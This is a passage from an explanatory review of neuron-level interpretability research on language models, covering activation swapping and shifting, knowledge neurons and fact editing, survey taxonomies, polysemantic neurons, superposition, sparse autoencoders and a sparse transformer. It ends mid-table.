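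Mueller and colleagues also swapped growing groups of neurons, starting with those that had the largest individual effects. In XGLM, the effect on simple English sentences peaked when they had swapped 16.5 per cent of the neurons. When a singular relative clause came between subject and verb, swapping almost every additional group increased the effect. Long-range agreement therefore seems to depend on most of XGLM's neurons, whereas one or two dominated it in the LSTMs.

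In multilingual BERT, swapping the best group of neurons on simple sentences produced an effect of about 340, but swapping all the neurons produced an effect near zero. Mueller and colleagues infer that a minority of neurons strongly push the model towards the correct verb, while many others weakly push it away. They therefore argue that testing only a model's output underestimates its sensitivity to syntax.

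The large effect could also arise because swapping only some of the neurons puts the network in a mixed state, computed partly from a singular sentence and partly from a plural one. Each value occurs on ordinary sentences, but the combination may never occur. The effect therefore shows that these neurons can shift the model's choice of verb, but not necessarily that other neurons counteract them in normal use.

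### Shifting activations towards another class

Antverg and Belinkov developed a method that needs no matched sentences. To change a word from label z to label z′, say from masculine to feminine, they take the top k neurons of a ranking and replace each activation h with

h + α [q(z′) − q(z)]

where q(z) is the same class average as in the Probeless score. The coefficient α is largest for the highest-ranked neuron, where it equals a chosen number β, and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked one.

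The goal was to change only the chosen property of the word, so the score is the share of all predictions that have the correct lemma (dictionary form) but the wrong value for that property. If the original word is "makes" and the property is tense, "made" counts, but "make" and "prepared" do not.

In layer 2 of multilingual BERT, shifting the top 50 neurons of the Probeless ranking for Spanish gender produced the intended error in 37 per cent of cases. The overall error rate was 49 per cent, so about three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced the intended error in 0 per cent of cases, with an overall error rate of 1 per cent. Shifting neurons from the bottom of a ranking had no effect on the output.

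A simple example shows why the two interventions can have such different effects. Suppose a later layer adds up 100 neurons, each of which is 1 for masculine words and −1 for feminine ones, and treats the word as masculine if the sum is positive. For a masculine word, zeroing 20 neurons lowers the sum from 100 to 80, and setting them to their feminine value of −1 lowers it to 60, so the word is still treated as masculine in both cases. But shifting each of the 20 in the feminine direction by eight times the gap between its masculine and feminine averages changes its value from 1 to −15. This lowers the sum to −220, so the word is no longer treated as masculine.

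Antverg and Belinkov settled on a β of 8. A β of 1 would move the top neuron from its typical masculine value to its typical feminine one, so their shift moves it far past the typical feminine value. Smaller values of β changed the property less often, and larger ones caused more unrelated errors. The shift shows which way the model responds to these neurons, but it exaggerates how much their normal variation matters.

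The table gives scores for multilingual BERT at the point where altering more neurons stopped helping, with the number of altered neurons in brackets:

| Property and layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number, layer 12 | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
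| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |

Probeless usually had the highest score and needed the fewest neurons. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for probing with small sets of neurons, was usually the worst here. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that its success in probing may have come from the Gaussian classifier's ability to memorise words, which doesn't help when only the ranking matters. This can't be the whole explanation, because small sets from the Gaussian ranking also worked well with the linear probe.

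The Gaussian method tends to skip near-copies of neurons it has already chosen, so the intervention leaves those copies at their old values, which may also contribute.

The test also favours Probeless because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by this difference. For a property with two labels, no other choice of k neurons would produce a larger total shift. The Gaussian ranking can also include neurons that differ between classes mainly in spread, which the test would barely shift. Probeless's larger shifts may help explain why it also caused more unrelated errors than the other rankings.

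Probeless did not have an advantage in every model. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless overall, and for English tense in layer 7 it scored 34 per cent against 9 per cent.

### Knowledge neurons

The same approach has led to claims that particular neurons store facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the MLP neurons most responsible for the answer "Dublin". They regard the MLP as a memory. Its first matrix determines how strongly each neuron responds to the input. Its second matrix holds a vector for each neuron, and the MLP adds that vector to its output in proportion to the neuron's activation.

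To score neurons, they used integrated gradients, one of several ways of attributing a model's output to its parts. (Relevance-based attribution is another.) Let w be the neuron's normal activation at the blank, and P(v) the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value v. The score is

w ∫₀¹ P′(aw) da

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's value. The integral adds up these rates as the neuron rises from zero to its normal activation, and Dai and colleagues approximated it with 20 steps.

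Since only this neuron changes, the exact integral is P(w) − P(0). If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.5 normally and 0.3 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.2. So the formula, as written, estimates the effect of zeroing each neuron.

Dai and colleagues then selected neurons in two steps:

1. For each prompt, they kept the neurons whose scores were above 20 per cent of the highest score.
2. Among these, they kept the neurons that most of the prompts for the same fact had in common. They started with a threshold of 70 per cent of prompts and adjusted it until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

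The second step should remove neurons that respond to the wording or syntax of a particular prompt. Dai and colleagues ended up with an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but they had chosen the threshold to give a number in this range, so the result does not show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. These are relative changes, so a 29 per cent drop takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.355, and the correct answer may still be the model's first choice. Part of the drop is also expected, because the scores select neurons that lower the probability when set to zero.

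Tests on new text offer more independent support. Dai and colleagues collected web passages for 27,738 facts and hid the answer. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on passages that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the first part. For the capital of Ireland, the passages with the highest activations stated that Dublin is the capital, while those with the lowest only mentioned the city. The neurons may therefore respond to descriptions of capitals as well as to this fact. Two facts of the same kind shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two unrelated facts shared 0.09.

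### Editing facts and grammar

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts permanently. For each knowledge neuron they changed its vector v in the second matrix to

v − t + 8t′

where t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one. They tested ten facts for each of 34 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a country's capital. The model's answer changed in 48.5 per cent of cases and became the intended one in 34.4 per cent. With the same number of random neurons, the rates were 4.7 and 0 per cent.

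The edit depends on the choice of neurons, but its success doesn't establish that those neurons stored the old fact. Adding a large multiple of the embedding for "Paris" to a neuron's vector will tend to make "Paris" more likely whenever that neuron is active, whatever the neuron did before. Random neurons may have failed because they were inactive on the prompt. A better comparison would use other neurons in the same layers that are just as active on the prompt.

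In another experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations by setting the vectors of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the result in perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. When they targeted birthplaces, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 for that relation but only from 120.3 to 121.6 for the others. Erasing work locations was less selective, raising perplexity by 141 per cent for that relation and by 10 per cent for the others.

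In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues applied the method to syntax and found that it could also edit some grammatical patterns. They consider it an oversimplification to say that these neurons store knowledge. Choosing "these" rather than "this" before a plural noun doesn't involve recalling a fact about the world. If the same procedure finds neurons for that choice too, its success with facts can't show that the neurons specifically store facts. The neurons may just make certain words more likely after certain patterns.

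The filtering step does not rule this out. Dai and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for a fact, but the correct answer stayed the same. A neuron that promotes "Dublin", or city names in general, would therefore pass the filter even if it had nothing to do with capitals.

This objection is about what the neurons represent, so it could hold even if they do affect factual answers. Researchers have continued to look for such neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) evaluates them by how much suppressing them impairs the target knowledge and how well it preserves other knowledge. Suppressing the neurons found by an earlier method did little harm to other knowledge but also had less effect on the target. Measuring both effects helps researchers avoid mistaking general damage for the loss of one fact. It does not address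 Niu and colleagues' objection, because a neuron that only promotes the answer word could pass both tests.

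## How surveys set neuron-level analysis apart

Early papers that examined single neurons were usually about another topic, such as translation, image captions or sentiment, and surveys did not at first treat them as a separate line of work. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, sorted methods for analysing neural language models into themes that included predicting linguistic properties from activations, visualisation, specially built test sets, adversarial examples and explanations of individual predictions.

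Single neurons appear in two places in that scheme. Under visualisation, Belinkov and Glass mention Karpathy and colleagues' coloured text, a neuron that tracks a word's position in the sentence, and NeuroX, software for finding individual neurons in translation models. Under "other methods", they put the ablations of Bau and colleagues and a 2016 study by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, who erased single dimensions and measured how the probability of each label changed. They found that some word embeddings concentrated information in individual dimensions, while hidden layers spread it more widely.

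Belinkov and Glass also warned that most of this research was correlational. In one translation study, a classifier correctly predicted tense from the model's sentence vectors about 90 per cent of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79 per cent of the time.

Three years later, Belinkov (2021) reviewed research that uses probes in *Probing Classifiers*. His definition of a probe covers any intermediate output of a model, so it could apply to a single neuron, but the review concentrates on what whole representations contain. In a footnote, he excludes Bau and colleagues and Lakretz and colleagues because they intervened in models without using probing classifiers. That reason doesn't quite fit Lakretz and colleagues, who found their syntax units with a linear regression and then zeroed them.

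Other reviewers used "interpretation" in a sense that excluded neurons. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, classified methods by whether they trace a prediction to training examples, to parts of the input, or to both.

### The case for a separate field

In a survey released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022, Sajjad and colleagues brought the neuron studies, many of which they had written themselves, together under one name. They argue that earlier research, which they call representation analysis, measures how much information about a property a representation contains, while neuron analysis examines how that information is structured. Researchers use neuron analysis to study whether some neurons specialise, and how widely and redundantly the network spreads the information.

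The distinction is real, since a probe's accuracy doesn't reveal how a model arranges the information. But Sajjad and colleagues define neurons broadly enough to include the outputs of transformer layers. The axes of those outputs are largely arbitrary, so the way information is arranged along them may be uninformative.

They give neuron analysis three objectives:

1. Given a property, rank the neurons by their relevance to it.
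2. Given a neuron, find the properties it represents.
3. Given a set of neurons, find those that encode similar knowledge.

For all three objectives, they represent a neuron as a list of its activations over a dataset, one per word. None of the objectives refers to the model's output, so a study could achieve all three without showing that the model uses any of the neurons.

Sajjad and colleagues divide the methods into five families. Visualisation means reading a neuron's activations over text. Corpus-based methods either look for what the texts that activate a neuron most strongly have in common or compare its activations with where a property occurs. Probing-based methods train a classifier and use it to rank neurons. Causation-based methods ablate neurons or attribute predictions to them. The fifth family holds miscellaneous methods that don't fit the other four.

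The fifth family is a mixed group of methods, including generated strings, clustering and the search for similar neurons across models. Another is matrix factorisation, which splits the table of activations for a text into a few factors, each a group of neurons that act together. The survey identifies only one application of matrix factorisation to language models, in a blog post.

### What the comparison shows about causation

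Sajjad and colleagues compare the methods on seven attributes. Scope is global if the method describes a neuron's role over many examples, and local if it explains the neuron in one example. The others are the method's input, its output, how well it scales to many neurons, whether it needs a person to interpret the results, whether it needs labelled data, and whether it connects the neuron with the model's prediction. These are their ratings for a linear probe and for ablation:

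| Attribute | Linear probe | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Global | Both |
| Input | Concept | Concept or output class |
| Output | Neurons | Neurons |
| Scalability | High | Medium |
| Needs a person | No | No |
| Needs labelled data | Yes | No |
| Causation | No | Yes |

Of the twelve methods in the comparison, only ablation and the attribution method of Dai and colleagues are marked "yes" for causation. The other ten identify neurons that encode something, or neurons that resemble one another, without testing whether the model depends on them.

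These ratings cover how a method selects neurons, not everything researchers did with them afterward. The search for similar neurons across models is rated "no", although Bau and colleagues went on to ablate the neurons they found and to change the tense of translations with them. The method of Suau and colleagues is also rated "no", although they steered GPT-2 with the expert neurons they found. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) make the same distinction in *Mechanistic?*, writing that many neuron studies used interventions to validate their findings but few proposed methods were causal by design. The evidence that models use particular neurons is therefore broader than two rows out of twelve suggest.

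Some of the other ratings are also debatable. Ablation needs no labels if one only measures overall performance, but Lakretz and colleagues used sentences for which they knew the correct verb form. Sajjad and colleagues list Mu and Andreas's method among those that start from a concept and return neurons, although it does the reverse.

### Summary claims and admitted gaps

Sajjad and colleagues conclude that neurons capture linguistic knowledge ranging from parts of words to syntactic dependencies. They also conclude that lower layers mainly capture words, while higher layers mainly capture longer-range structure, and that networks store much of this information redundantly. They add that one can extract a small optimal set of neurons for any concept.

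The first conclusion is well supported if "capture" means only that activations predict these properties. The pattern across layers is less general, since BERT had top neurons in every layer. The claim about small optimal sets is too strong, because the practical methods aren't guaranteed to find the best set, and other sets of the same size sometimes did nearly as well.

Sajjad and colleagues also differ from the original papers on a few details. They claim that two fastText neurons are enough for any grammatical property. They also credit Karpathy and colleagues with finding a neuron that tracks a word's position in the sentence, but that neuron tracked position in the line.

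When Sajjad and colleagues surveyed the field, most methods ignored interactions between neurons because trying every combination would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues had combined L1 and L2 penalties partly to keep groups of correlated neurons together, but nobody had tested how well this worked. Sajjad and colleagues suggested trying evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best sets found so far. Such a search could find neurons that are useful only together, though it wouldn't be guaranteed to find the best set.

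Another gap was the reliance on categories that people had defined in advance. A model might divide words in ways that no standard grammar describes, and a probe for nouns would then give an incomplete picture. Belinkov raises the same problem for probing in general and adds that the available labelled datasets are often in English. He mentions that Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to avoid predefined categories by letting an algorithm group representations by itself. Some groups matched known properties, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others were new.

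*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that did not require specifying any behaviour beforehand. The search found thousands of groups, including ones for grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests for being both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. Small groups therefore account for some of the model's behaviour, but the tests found none for the remaining prompts.

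The field also had no agreed benchmark listing the right neurons for a property, so researchers could not compare studies, even of the same model. Fan and colleagues later proposed using agreement between methods as a substitute. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes a similar problem across interpretability research, with little unity and most studies using their own evaluations. It reorganises the field by mediator, the kind of internal component through which an input affects the output. Under this scheme, a neuron is one candidate among several, and researchers have to show that it suits their purpose better than the others.

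Finally, Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge that most studies didn't establish whether the model uses the neurons those studies identified. This is the most serious gap, because even a perfect ranking of neurons by what they encode wouldn't show whether the model uses them.

Sajjad and colleagues treat neurons with several meanings, which they call "polysemous", as a difficulty for visualisation and as one finding among many, but do not list them among the open issues. They give three examples of the finding. A 2019 study by Xin, Lin and Yu fits best, since it found neurons that each captured several concepts. Suau and colleagues searched for expert neurons for each sense of a word separately, which does not show that one neuron responds to several senses. Bau and colleagues reported a neuron that is positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, but it represents a single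 property, tense.

The difficulty also affects methods other than visualisation. For example, a neuron could rank first for past tense and respond just as strongly to city names, but a ranking made only from labelled verbs would not show this.

### A second community with similar questions

Meanwhile, researchers in the field now known as mechanistic interpretability were also becoming interested in such neurons, at first in image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how this field and the older NLP community came to study the same models with limited contact.

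The NLP community developed around academic conferences. Its main workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the field's leading conference added an interpretability track in 2020. That March, OpenAI researchers began the Circuits thread, a series of articles that explained neurons in image classifiers through the weights connecting them. Chris Olah, who led this work, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a prediction. Some of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021.

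This was a new direction in image research, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that for language models it continued existing NLP research. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP and often joined because they believed AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

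The newcomers, in turn, could easily miss the earlier studies. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, after most of the work on number units, translation neurons and rankings. One guide credits a 2022 paper with activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts, but Finlayson and colleagues had used the method in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

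The neglect was mutual. Sajjad and colleagues cite a 2018 article by Olah and colleagues on image models, but nothing from the Circuits thread, which had already discussed neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

Saphra and Wiegreffe support their account of the friction partly with social media posts in which NLP researchers complain that others are reinventing their methods. These posts show that the complaint was common enough to notice, but not how often either side overlooked the other. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) offers firmer evidence for the NLP side, using a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers to show that NLP researchers outside interpretability often cite interpretability work. However, the graph starts from papers at two NLP conferences, so it is poorly suited to measuring whether people writing on forums knew this work.

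### What later surveys include

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, "mechanistic" has at least four meanings. The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, while a looser technical definition covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to work by members of the newer community, or to all interpretability research. Only the two causal methods in the comparison by Sajjad and colleagues clearly meet the strict definition, while all twelve meet the looser technical one.

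NLP researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic interpretability, which makes it hard to measure the field's growth by counting papers that use the name. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) classifies about 12 per cent of interpretability papers in NLP as mechanistic and finds that the shares of different approaches have been generally stable over the past decade. The name dates from 2020, so the category presumably includes earlier papers that did not use it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) proposes defining mechanistic interpretability as the part of research on models' internals that translates their computations into algorithms people can understand.

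Some recent papers draw on both traditions. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues and the language-specific neurons of Tang and colleagues as part of mechanistic interpretability. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Durrani and colleagues and Antverg and Belinkov alongside OpenAI's automated explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists the 2018 study by Dalvi and colleagues in its references, along with papers on circuits and sparse autoencoders.

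Other histories draw on different work. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) illustrates early work on individual neurons with studies of image models, then covers distributed representations and sparse autoencoders. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains neuron analysis through work from 2022 and 2023, including the GPT-4 explanations and Foote and colleagues' method for graphing the token sequences that activate a neuron. The graphs predicted activations well in early layers but less well in later ones.

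*Understanding Large Language Models* also equates a high activation with a large effect on later layers and the output. But the effect also depends on the neuron's outgoing weights. When Dai and colleagues altered highly active neurons for comparison, BERT's answers hardly changed.

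## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A label such as "plural" or "days of the week" doesn't describe a neuron fairly if the neuron also responds to other things, as many do. A neuron that responds to several things with no apparent connection is called polysemantic. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe polysemanticity as a core problem for work on single neurons. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the layer's activation space instead of its own neuron.

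### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store whether a text is about music, football or cooking. It can place the three features 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0) for music

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for football

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for cooking

If the features have the values x₁, x₂ and x₃, the two neurons have the activations

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃

Both neurons are polysemantic. The first has a value of 1 for music and −0.5 for football or cooking, and the second has a value of 0.87 for football and −0.87 for cooking.

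A later layer can read out feature i by computing w_i · h. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature that is present lowers the readouts of the other two. This unwanted effect is called interference. The table gives the readouts for music, football and cooking, before and after a ReLU:

| Features present | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Music (1) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
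| Music (1) and football (1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Music (1) and football (0.4) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three (1 each) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readouts are exactly right. With two, each feature's readout loses half of the other feature's value, which the ReLU can't correct, and a weak feature can disappear. With all three present, the features cancel out.

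Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when present. The expected squared error is then

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to use one neuron for each of two features and always guess p for the third. This gives an expected error of p − p². The triangle has a lower expected error whenever p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller. Without the ReLU, even the best-scaled triangle would do no better than leaving out one feature.

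### Rare features share neurons

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They generated data in which each feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructed them as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature.

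With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then only 72 degrees apart, so some interference is positive and a ReLU alone doesn't remove it. The network learned a slightly negative b, which pushes small positive readouts below zero. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

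These hidden dimensions have no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When each was present 15 per cent of the time, the layer contained both dedicated and polysemantic neurons, with two still representing a single feature each and the other three sharing several features. At about 8 per cent and below, all five neurons were polysemantic.

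Language seems to suit superposition because it has many useful features, most of which are absent from most tokens. A large layer also has far more room for features than two neurons do, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much carries over from their toy networks to real ones. For the networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, they also showed only the best of 1,000 training runs at each sparsity.

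Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. If a layer stores tense in one neuron and number in another, rotating the layer makes each neuron respond to both, although there are still only two features. Little in a transformer causes features in its layer outputs to align with individual coordinates, so polysemantic coordinates there are weak evidence of superposition. MLP neurons are a better place to look for it.

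### Describing neurons with logical formulas

Mu and Andreas's method can reveal several meanings because it describes a neuron with a logical formula instead of a single concept. It starts from the concepts with the best IoU and repeatedly extends the ten best formulas with AND, OR or NOT. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons in an image classifier and judged 31 per cent of the neurons polysemantic.

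That share depends on whether the reader notices what the concepts have in common. One neuron detects vertical rails, but the dataset has no label for them, so the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random list. Of the 88 neurons that Mu and Andreas counted as meaningful, 28 had formulas like this.

The share also reflects only the top 0.5 per cent of each neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends the analysis to a wider range of activations and finds that about 85 per cent of image neurons are polysemantic.

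Neither figure applies to language models. The language model Mu and Andreas studied reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Their concepts were words and parts of speech in either sentence, and the share of words the two sentences have in common. Many neurons matched crude rules. One was active mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and pushed the model towards "contradiction".

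Another neuron's formula combined high word overlap with the presence of "basket" or "tv" in the first sentence. The formula's IoU was only 0.118, so it leaves most of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. The neuron may really respond to these words as well as to overlap, or the search may have added them because they slightly improved the score.

The model tended to be less accurate when neurons with better-fitting formulas were active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas explain that simple rules about words are not enough to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that matches such a rule probably implements an unreliable shortcut.

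### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for both dedicated and superposed features in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models. For more than 100 features, they trained probes that could use at most k neurons, varying k from 256 down to 1. For small k, they used an optimisation algorithm that was guaranteed to find the best set of neurons, but only among those that passed an initial filter based on the difference in a neuron's average activation with and without the feature. The search could therefore miss neurons that are informative only in combination.

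Good accuracy with a single neuron (k = 1) suggests that the neuron is dedicated to the feature. If the probe needs several neurons to be accurate, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of narrower features. A probe for "athlete", for instance, might need several neurons because each responds to one sport. One can distinguish these cases by checking whether an individual athlete activates several of the neurons or only one.

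The clearest dedicated neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found respond to the kind of text a token belongs to. One is active on French text, and another on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. When they fixed a French neuron at zero, the model's loss rose on French text and barely changed on other text. Loss on French text rose by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has about 524,000.

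The clearest cases of superposition involved compound words. For 21 pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that were active on the pair but not on either word in other combinations. They found many that distinguished the pair from these other combinations almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires on both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven".

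The model can still recognise a compound if several polysemantic neurons respond to it but otherwise respond to mostly different phrases. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 5 on "social security", and each reaches 8 on other phrases that differ from neuron to neuron. Their sum is then 15 on "social security" and at most 8 on anything else, so a threshold of 12 separates them, although no threshold on a single neuron would. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations they observed.

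Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at any given token, so the pairs never interfere by occurring together, as in the triangle with one feature present. Gurnee and colleagues found most signs of superposition in the first quarter of the layers and the apparently dedicated neurons mainly in the middle layers.

They do not claim that any neuron is truly dedicated. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which could count as part of its meaning or as an exception. Rare second meanings are very hard to rule out. If a neuron responds to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of one million tokens has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it.

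Test data can also hide common second meanings. Less than half of one neuron's activations were on the titles of scientific papers, and the rest were on section headings. It still had an F1 score above 0.95 as a title detector, because headings are a tiny fraction of all the text that isn't a title.

### A neuron with a rare strong meaning and a common weak one

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can all show one meaning even if the neuron fires more often on another. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on X, which makes up 0.1 per cent of tokens, 3 on Y, which makes up 1 per cent, and 0 on everything else. A million tokens would include 1,000 cases of X and 10,000 of Y. The top 20 examples, or even the top 1,000, would all show X, but about 91 per cent of the tokens on which the neuron fires would be Y.

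The usual measures disagree about which of the two the neuron represents:

| Measure, over all tokens | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings | 9% | 91% |
| Share of total activation | 25% | 75% |
| Correlation between label and activation | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| IoU, activations above zero | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The label "X" is accurate for the neuron's strongest activations but misses ten times as many firings as it covers. A correlation score like OpenAI's doesn't reveal this, because large activations dominate the correlation and make the score slightly higher for "X" than for "Y". Reading random passages on which the neuron fires, instead of only the top ones, would show Y almost immediately. Here a single dataset is misleading because the reader sees only the passages with the strongest activations, whereas in the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found,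 each dataset suggests a different meaning.

Average precision would make this neuron a perfect expert for X, while IoU would rank it highly for Y and poorly for X. Both results are correct, because the two measures assess different things. If a researcher has labelled only X, and the labelled texts happen to contain no Y, the neuron gets a perfect score for X on every measure in the table. The neuron does separate X from everything else in those texts, but this doesn't show that it is "for" X, or that X explains its behaviour on other text.

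Findings that a small set of neurons is enough to predict a property also hold when those neurons respond to several unrelated things, because they require only that the neurons carry the information. If one neuron responds to both X and Y, a probe on several neurons can still tell X from Y if the other neurons respond differently to the two.

Ablating the neuron by setting its activation to zero changes ten times as many tokens with Y as with X. If the damage is proportional to the activation, three quarters of it falls on Y, so a rise in the model's overall loss is weak evidence about X. Removing the neuron to make the model forget X will also damage its handling of Y. However, if the ablation makes the model do worse on sentences that contain X but not Y, the model uses the neuron for those sentences.

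The experiments of Lakretz and colleagues remain convincing even if the plural unit also responds to something else in other kinds of text. They compared sentences that differ mainly in grammatical number, so zeroing the unit shows that their LSTM relies on it for agreement with plural subjects. If the unit could respond to something else, though, its name would be too narrow. Similarly, the sentiment neuron's accuracy of 92 per cent was measured on all the test reviews, including those with moderate activations, but it doesn't show how the neuron behaves on other kinds of text.

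### Replacing neurons with learned features

If features are directions, one can try to find the directions and study those instead of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations x of a layer. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The vector f has many more entries than x, and the penalty in the second term keeps most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_d is a direction, and f_i is the strength of the i-th direction in x. For the two neurons that store music, football and cooking, an SAE with three entries in f could learn the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃. Newer versions often drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of f.

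Two papers made this approach popular in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer and found them easier to interpret than its neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used automated explanations and scores in the style of OpenAI's. Their SAE features scored higher than neurons and the coordinates of the residual stream. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are an easy baseline to beat. Automated scores can also overlook the weaker activations of SAE features, as they do for neurons.

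A more basic weakness is that an SAE learns to reproduce a layer's activations, not the computation behind them, so some of its features may help with reconstruction even though the model doesn't use them. SAEs can also score about as well on common automated measures when trained on transformers with random weights as when trained on real models, so good scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. Testing this directly requires a model whose true features are already known.

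### A model with sparse neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built such a model. It has five layers and learned from short children's stories. Its MLP computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, so fewer than one in a thousand is active on any token. The MLP's output is then a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, which is exactly the kind of structure that an SAE looks for.

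Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one MLP, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output vector and the closest SAE direction was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. Random directions would reach about 0.24, because each match is the closest of 8,192 candidates in only 256 dimensions. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. The SAE failed to recover most of the true vectors accurately, even under conditions that matched its assumptions.

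The model's own neurons were much easier to interpret than those of ordinary transformers. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o mini read the contexts that activated it most and wrote a description. Using only that description, it then had to sort 20 new contexts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The average accuracies were:

| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
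| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
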